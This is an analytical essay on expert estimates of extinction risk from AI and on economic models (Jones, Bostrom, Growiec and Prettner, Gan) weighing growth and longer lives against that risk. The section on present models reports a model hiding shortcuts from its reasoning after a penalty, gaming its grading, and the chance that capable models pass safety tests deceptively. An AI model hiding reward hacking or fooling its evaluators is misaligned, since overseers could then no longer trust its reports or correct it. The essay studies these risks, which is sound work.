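In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, responded with the estimate in the first row of this table.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
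| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next ten years | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | open | September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | open | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | open | quoted in 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "doom" | open | listed in 2025 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | more than 95% | "doom" | open | listed in 2025 |
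| Yann LeCun | less than 0.01% | "doom" | open | listed in 2025 |

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, so a difference in expertise does not explain their disagreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the figures for Bengio and Amodei, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the last three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

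Hinton's estimate also varies by source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a Wikipedia list that gives it as 50%. That figure comes from an interview in which a journalist asked Hinton whether he was as optimistic about finding a good way forward as he was concerned, and he replied, "I'm kind of 50-50 on that." It is hard to tell from this answer what chance he gave to extinction.

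Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it. They are campaigning to stop anyone from building it, so they could consistently give a much lower figure for the chance that AI will actually kill everyone.

### How the question changes the answer

The period an estimate covers matters a great deal. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him and then describes the estimate as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030 and about 54% by 2100.

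Estimates of the danger also depend on how severe an outcome they cover. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe. Experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing one by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a chance of no more than 1% that AI would kill over 800 million people by the same year.

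Humanity could also lose control of AI without going extinct. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. If so, a 20% chance of losing control would mean a 5% chance of extinction, though on the impersonal view the other 15%, in which some people survive, might be almost as bad.

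Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving random groups different questions. One group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave at least 10%, a difference just large enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

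The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question as the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan and colleagues let AI researchers describe their worries in their own words instead of naming outcomes in advance. Very few brought up the end of humanity, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). But somebody who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might still mention misinformation first, because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend working on risks that already concern the public instead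 of speculating about future ones.

Finally, an estimate may cover all futures or only those in which somebody builds superintelligence. The break-even formula requires the second kind. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and AI could cause extinction only if it does. Hubinger's 10% would then imply a risk of at least 20% if somebody builds it. Using 10% in the formula would make building superintelligence look safer than Hubinger thinks it is.

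### Reasoning through the steps

Instead of guessing the total, one can estimate each step of the argument and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written in 2021. He gave a 65% chance that advanced, goal-directed AI would be feasible by 2070, and 80% that people would then have strong incentives to build it. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones at 40%. If all that held, he gave 65% to AIs seeking power in seriously harmful ways, 40% to their going on to disempower humanity, and 95% to this being an existential catastrophe. The product is

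0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps shows where people disagree, but small changes to each step compound. Six steps at 60% each give a total of about 5%, at 80% about 26%, and at 90% about 53%. The choice of steps matters even more. With six steps at 60% each, the probability of catastrophe is about 5% if all six must go wrong to cause it, but about 95% if all six must go right for humanity to survive. Much of the gap between moderate and extreme estimates comes from disagreement over which outcome requires the long chain of events.

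Sceptics usually reject an early step in the argument. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human help. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but after seventy years they still cannot get them to work together and sustain one another. Likewise, he argues, AI that improves particular algorithms under human direction is far from a system that keeps redesigning itself. He also asks how training towards a fixed objective could produce a new conceptual framework, such as general relativity.

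The comparison offers limited reassurance, because AI could become dangerously capable while people are still helping to improve it. METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and this estimate does not assume that AI works alone. An AI also would not need to discover new physics to overpower people. Klainerman's argument gives more reason to doubt a sudden, fully automatic intelligence explosion than to dismiss the danger.

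In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, another mathematician, Timothy Gowers (2026), describes trying to reach a view as an outsider. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared that taking it seriously would give him moral responsibilities he did not want. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and argued mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now places his arguments from that time in the bottom layer of the debate, among the objections that come to mind first. The layers above it contain the usual replies, then the replies to those, and so on.

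The usual reply to his argument is that an AI only needs to behave as though it wanted something. A chess program feels no desire to win, but it will still take an undefended queen. One can answer that chess programs pursue a fixed goal in a tiny world and that a general AI may not be so consistent, depending on what training produces. Gowers has read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found it better than he expected, but he is still too uncertain to recommend a particular position.

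He has nevertheless joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the total risk is 2% or 50%. The case for safety research therefore depends on an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, but deciding whether to build superintelligence requires an estimate of the total risk.

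### What present models reveal

Experiments can help with one of the most disputed steps, whether training gives an AI the goals its developers intend. The results from 2026 are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing temptation oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but made no difference in separate audits.

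This shows that good behaviour can carry over to new situations and that some ways of teaching it work much better than others. It is evidence against the idea that developers can train an AI only to pass particular tests. But a model that behaves well in a fictional dilemma has not had a real chance to seize power, and these models were too weak to do so.

Jack Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, was less encouraging in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw one kind of training fail to carry over. Poor generalisation is worrying because a superintelligence would face choices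 unlike anything in its training. It might then try to take over, but it might also just be unreliable.

Developers can also look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated its improvement. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

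Such a result is less reassuring the more a model can hide. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a safe model passes a test like Google's 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%. If a more capable dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 18.5%. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety in a superintelligence than in a present model, unless developers find a way to check its goals that it cannot fool. Lindsey reports progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

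Bad behaviour in present models is also limited evidence of the danger. Developers can study it and change their methods. Google, for example, can avoid penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. But this gives developers less protection against faults that appear only once an AI is capable enough to benefit from them.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Shendruk quotes their claim that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. She points out that rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of data. Estimates of extinction risk have no similar basis, and averaging many of them doesn't provide one.

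Researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities support some of this criticism. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. The date for all tasks also depended on how the question was asked: it was 17 years away when respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. People who are this inconsistent about when AI will reach human level are unlikely to be precise about what it will do afterwards.

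Reporting can introduce further errors. A discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes one that the institute later corrected. The panel had predicted how its own members would judge future progress, but these predictions were reported as the probability of that progress. The two can differ, just as someone may expect 20% of a jury to vote for conviction and still be sure that the defendant is innocent.

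Some forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025, the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Klainerman recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was already 3.1 hours. If progress is faster than the panel expected, its 10% estimate for a rapid-progress world is a better guide to its view of the danger than its 2% estimate for a slow-progress world.

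Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, whose median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Predicting next year's benchmark scores is much easier than predicting extinction, but the result makes it harder to dismiss their worry as ignorance of the technology.

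A government that declines to estimate the risk must still decide whether to let companies build superintelligence. If it lets them because the benefits are so large, it is assuming that the risk is not too high. An unreliable estimate of 10% is no reason to act as if the risk were zero, because the true figure could be higher as well as lower. There are rules for choosing without probabilities, but they also favor one action over another.

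The size of the benefit affects how much the unreliability of these estimates matters. If a good outcome is worth ten times as much as life without superintelligence, the break-even risk is 90%, and only Yudkowsky's figure in the table is higher. If it is worth only 1.1 times as much, the break-even risk is 9%, and every figure except LeCun's is higher. The choice then depends on the kind of disagreement that nobody knows how to settle.

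Ajeya Cotra worries about existential risk, but in *Science and speculation* (2026) she is more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than most people who share that worry. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. Strict standards of evidence help people with different biases to agree, but meeting them takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and something like a scientific consensus emerged only about eighty years later. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, governments may have to decide before the evidence meets those standards.

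### Why danger and benefit rise together

An AI that can plan a research programme, run laboratories and persuade officials to approve a drug could use the same abilities to resist being switched off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that its panel expects faster progress to increase both the benefits and the danger. The median expert puts the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, expected US life expectancy in 2100 is also higher, at 95 years instead of 85, and expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are lower, at 500,000 instead of 1.65 million.

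Multiplying an average risk by an average benefit can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose that life without superintelligence is worth 1 and that two cases are equally likely. In the first, AI is only moderately powerful, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a good outcome worth 1.1. In the second, it is extremely powerful, with a 30% risk and a good outcome worth 10. The average risk is 16% and the average good outcome is worth 5.55, so multiplying the averages gives an expected value of 0.84 × 5.55, or about 4.7. The correct figure is the average of the two cases, 0.5 × 0.98 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 10, or about 4.0. Using the averages overstates the value of building superintelligence because the largest benefits come in the case where catastrophe is most likely.

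The link between the benefits and the danger is not fixed, however. Better alignment methods would lower the danger without preventing any cures, and an AI limited to predicting protein structures has little ability to seize power. The benefits may also level off sooner than the danger. Once an AI can solve ageing, a more capable one would add little to human health but would be harder to control.

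## Weighing economic growth against extinction

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. Economists routinely compare extra income with a risk of death, and some have used the same methods to ask how large a chance of extinction faster growth could justify. The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Jones uses simple models to find out which assumptions the decision to stop AI depends on, but does not try to settle whether to stop it.

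### How much better money can make a life

The most important assumption is how fast extra money loses its value. Economists describe this with a utility function, which turns a person's yearly consumption, c, into a number for how good that year is. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ (gamma) is 1, the natural logarithm of c replaces the second term. Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death.

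Gamma measures risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never exceed ū. Suppose a coin toss would halve your consumption for life if it came up tails. With a gamma of 1, you would take the bet if heads more than doubled your consumption. With a gamma of 2, even infinite consumption on heads would only just make up for the risk.

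Jones bases ū on the value of a year of life. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. That is about six times average yearly consumption, which he takes to be $40,000. If today's consumption is set to 1, ū must be 6 for a gamma of 1 and 7 for a gamma of 2. With a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, so even infinite consumption would raise its value by only a sixth, from 6 today to 7.

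### Running a dangerous AI for a while

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever.

Running the AI for another year raises consumption by g. It also brings a chance δ of losing a life whose value, measured in years of consumption, is v(c). People should therefore keep the AI on until

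v(c) = g ÷ δ

v(c) is u(c) / (c × u′(c)), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. v(c) rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, so that g ÷ δ is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, and the AI should run until that value reaches 10. With a gamma of 1, v(c) is 6 plus the logarithm of c, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold (e⁴). That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a gamma of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

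If the risk is 2% a year, g ÷ δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth about 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whether gamma is 1, 2 or 3. The advice changes at a risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones admits that his 1% and 2% are "completely made up". This is a serious weakness, because the advice can change from running the AI for 40 years to never switching it on between those two figures, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely.

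The answer also depends on how much a person consumes. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 7 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.5 years of consumption, and would use the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would refuse even at a 1% risk. Because the AI could kill everyone, using it would impose the same risk on people who have good reasons to disagree about taking it.

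Another weakness is that the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off. Tom Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With a gamma just above 1, AI-driven growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. It falls much less when AI-driven growth is very fast, because 2% growth without AI then matters little.

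### A single gamble

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and does not rely on a made-up figure for the risk of extinction. People choose once whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, either everyone dies immediately or growth is permanently faster. Jones then calculates the break-even risk with the same formula as before, 1 − V0/V1.

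For a gamma of 2, the value of the future is

7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g)

where r is the death rate plus a discount rate of 1%, net of births. Without AI, this comes to 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04, or 325. With 10% growth it comes to 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 342. The future is only 5% better, and the break-even risk is 4.9%. Jones's results for other cases are:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
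|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little when gamma is 2 or 3, partly because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit. If the economy did not grow without AI, the break-even risk for infinite consumption at a gamma of 2 would be 14.3%, twice the figure in the table.

If gamma is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. Those values are reasonable, but the evidence for them comes from how people respond to ordinary changes in income. Nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold or infinite rise.

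The median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance of extremely bad long-run effects at 5%. That is almost exactly the highest risk that 10% growth could justify if gamma is 2, and well over the limit if gamma is 3.

Jones assumes that a world without AI has no extinction risk, an assumption that Bostrom rejects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that further progress can provide defences against existing dangers, and that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest when growth is above zero. If the world already faced a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and AI removed it, the break-even risk for 10% growth and a gamma of 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 9.6%. But AI might also add to the existing dangers.

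### Why longer life counts for more

When gamma is 2, halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years, raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29%. Almost all of this increase comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but growth stayed at 2%, the break-even risk would still be about 26%.

Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change the number of years that people live. Extra consumption only makes those years better, and by less and less as people get richer, whereas a second century of life can be as good as the first. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. The figure is lower here because distant years count for less. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years of life applies the same principle to a far larger gain.

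Longer lives account for only part of the gain. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster, and the total includes the utility of the extra people. Anyone who gives less weight to people not yet born should accept less risk.

If narrower AI halved the death rate anyway, the future without superintelligence would be worth about 438 and the future with it about 458. The break-even risk would then fall from 29% to 4.3%, because faster growth would be the only benefit left.

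Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because from a selfish point of view each means a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse. A reason, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), is that when only some people die, the survivors can have children and continue their families and societies, which is impossible after extinction.

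They show the difference with discount rates. Suppose each person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance M of extinction. A selfish person discounts the future at a rate of about m + M, treating both risks alike. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts it at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. In a stable population, births offset ordinary deaths, so this second rate is about M.

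One can allow for this by giving extinction a value below zero. If the end of humanity is an additional loss as great as the loss of everyone's future, extinction has a value of −325 instead of 0. For a gamma of 2, the break-even risk then falls from 4.9% to 2.5% if AI only speeds up growth, and from 29% to 17% if it also lengthens lives.

### A much stricter limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a far more cautious conclusion than Jones. It compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% growth in an economy that AI controls, and discounts the future at 3% a year. If the danger is immediate extinction, the highest acceptable risk is 45% with a gamma of 1, but only 0.28% with a gamma of 1.5 and about 0.001% with a gamma of 2. With a gamma of 1.5, an AI certain to cause extinction would be acceptable only if it took at least 196 years to do so.

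Much of the gap comes from the value they put on life. In their utility function, a year of life at subsistence level is worth nothing, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption with a gamma of 1.5, and about 47,000 years with a gamma of 2. At Jones's figure of $40,000 a year, the first value is $17 million, more than American agencies usually assign to a whole life.

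If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, and everything else stays the same, the acceptable risk is about 16% with a gamma of 1.5 and 8% with a gamma of 2. Higher risk aversion still lowers the acceptable risk, but the result that almost no risk is acceptable depends on an implausibly high value of life.

Growiec and Prettner may be too generous to AI in another respect. They argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. They expect AI under human control to bring some extra growth, but leave this out of the comparison. If people could have 10% growth and stay in charge, handing over control would bring a much smaller benefit, and the 8% would fall to about 2%.

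### When the danger can be reduced

In Jones's models, the AI's level of danger is fixed, though he notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers it. Houlden tested a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with 30% growth once the AI is running. The pause was worthwhile only when gamma was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. When gamma is low, people run the AI for many years and benefit from the lower risk throughout, but when it is higher, they soon switch the AI off, so the pause mostly delays growth. A pause that made AI much safer could give a different result.

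*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes safety research in its model. A developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. In the model, at full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. A regulator limits the risk to roughly 1% a month and allows no stage of development to come more than 12 months late, in case a rival catches up.

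Without safety research, the most capable AI would pose about 57 times the risk allowed by the limit, so the developer would have to halve the risk almost six times. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available.

Gan proposes doing the safety research first. Computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that waited a year could do the research it would have done at full speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could use the rest for more safety work or to serve customers. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including all the value from the first two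 years. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, another version of the plan reduces their loss to 4.1%.

This greatly reduces the danger for a modest sacrifice, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario, no plan can meet both limits. An 8% risk could also be too high. If losing control is as bad as extinction, 10% growth alone would not justify an 8% risk at a gamma of 2, though longer lives could justify a risk of up to 29%.

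### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 per person that the US economy produces in a year. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could reasonably spend 5–10% of their income each year to remove it. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP by limiting economic activity during the Covid pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

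The right amount also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a total of one year's GDP would remove a quarter. If only the interests of people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year if future people together count for as much as the present population.

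Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the danger is small or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, for instance, it is best if the initial risk is assumed to be 0.1% instead of 1%.

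The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be worthwhile. Some of his choices are cautious. He lets the risk range from zero to 2%, although many AI researchers think it is higher. When he raises the upper limit to 10%, average spending rises to 20.7% of GDP. The least certain input is how much safety money can buy, for which he has no data.

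Greater danger might also make people less willing to invest in safety, because people who think humanity may soon end have less reason to make sacrifices for the future. This is the paradox in the title of Growiec and Prettner's 2025 paper. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit of $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today. If people come to believe in a 2% yearly risk of extinction and discount at 5%, it is worth only $23. But when the danger is greater, safety spending can also prevent more harm. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. The paradox is therefore most relevant to projects that take decades to produce benefits.

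Growiec and Prettner (2026) put the value of safety higher still. With a gamma of 1, people in an AI-run economy would permanently give up 87.5% of their annual consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Giving up seven-eighths of their consumption would put them only about seven years behind, because consumption increases eightfold in that time in an economy that grows by 30% a year.

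Governments can reach a similar conclusion without a model of AI growth. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

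They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they estimate, lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

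The weak point is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic, but they offer no direct evidence for either number.

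Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion, so a good result for the whole set does not prove that the AI part is worthwhile. But on the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

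## Weighing longer lives, and when to launch

In Jones's models, longer lives justified far more risk than faster growth did. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves out money and asks which choice would give people now alive the most years of life. He also ignores future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though it may be better to wait for the risk to fall first.

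### Surgery or Russian roulette

Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where refusing to play is safe and surviving the game gains you nothing. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but it might also bring many more years in better health. Bostrom responds to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally claim everyone dies if nobody builds it.

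The comparison works better for people who are already dying than for everyone else. The average person has about 40 years left, not a few months. A healthy 30-year-old with a condition that would be fatal at 75 would normally put off a dangerous operation until surgeons got better at it. Surgeons can also say how many earlier patients died, the patient can refuse, and a failed operation would kill nobody else.

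Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. If people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, the break-even risk is 97.1%. If they would have only 60 with it, the break-even risk is 33.3%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk would rise from 33.3% to 66.7% in the second case, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% in the first.

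### When to stop waiting

People might also launch later, after safety research has made superintelligence less dangerous, but some of them would die before the launch. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m1 the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let p be the risk of extinction at the launch and k the rate at which that risk falls. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, which is slightly more than 0.1 because the risk falls continuously.

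A successful launch gives each survivor 1/m1, or 1,400, more years on average. Delay adds expected life at a rate of kp/m1 by making the launch safer, plus one year for each year that passes before it. It also costs m0(1 − p)/m1, because people who die while waiting lose their chance of a much longer life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

kp/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

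p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)

With 10% safety progress a year, this is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, launching immediately would give people an average of 700 more years. Delay would at first add about 75 years of expected life per year and subtract only 17.5. The two become equal after 9.4 years. Launching then gives an average remaining life, counted from today, of about 910 years, even though a fifth of the population dies before the launch. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is only 8 months, and if it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

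The next table combines the launch rule with waiting times from Bostrom's results.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
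| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Faster progress on safety always lowers the risk that people should accept, but it does not always lengthen the wait. The wait is short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. If progress is very slow, many people would die while waiting for a small gain in safety, so the best choice in the model can be to launch immediately at a 50% risk of extinction.

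Version 1.0 of the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress a year, but the formula gives about 31 years. The published figure is the same as the one for a starting risk of 80%, so it is probably a copying error.

A more serious problem is the model's death rate of 1/40, which implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. The difference matters because the harm from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. Most people die when they are old, so an average of 40 remaining years does not mean that one person in 40 dies each year from now on.

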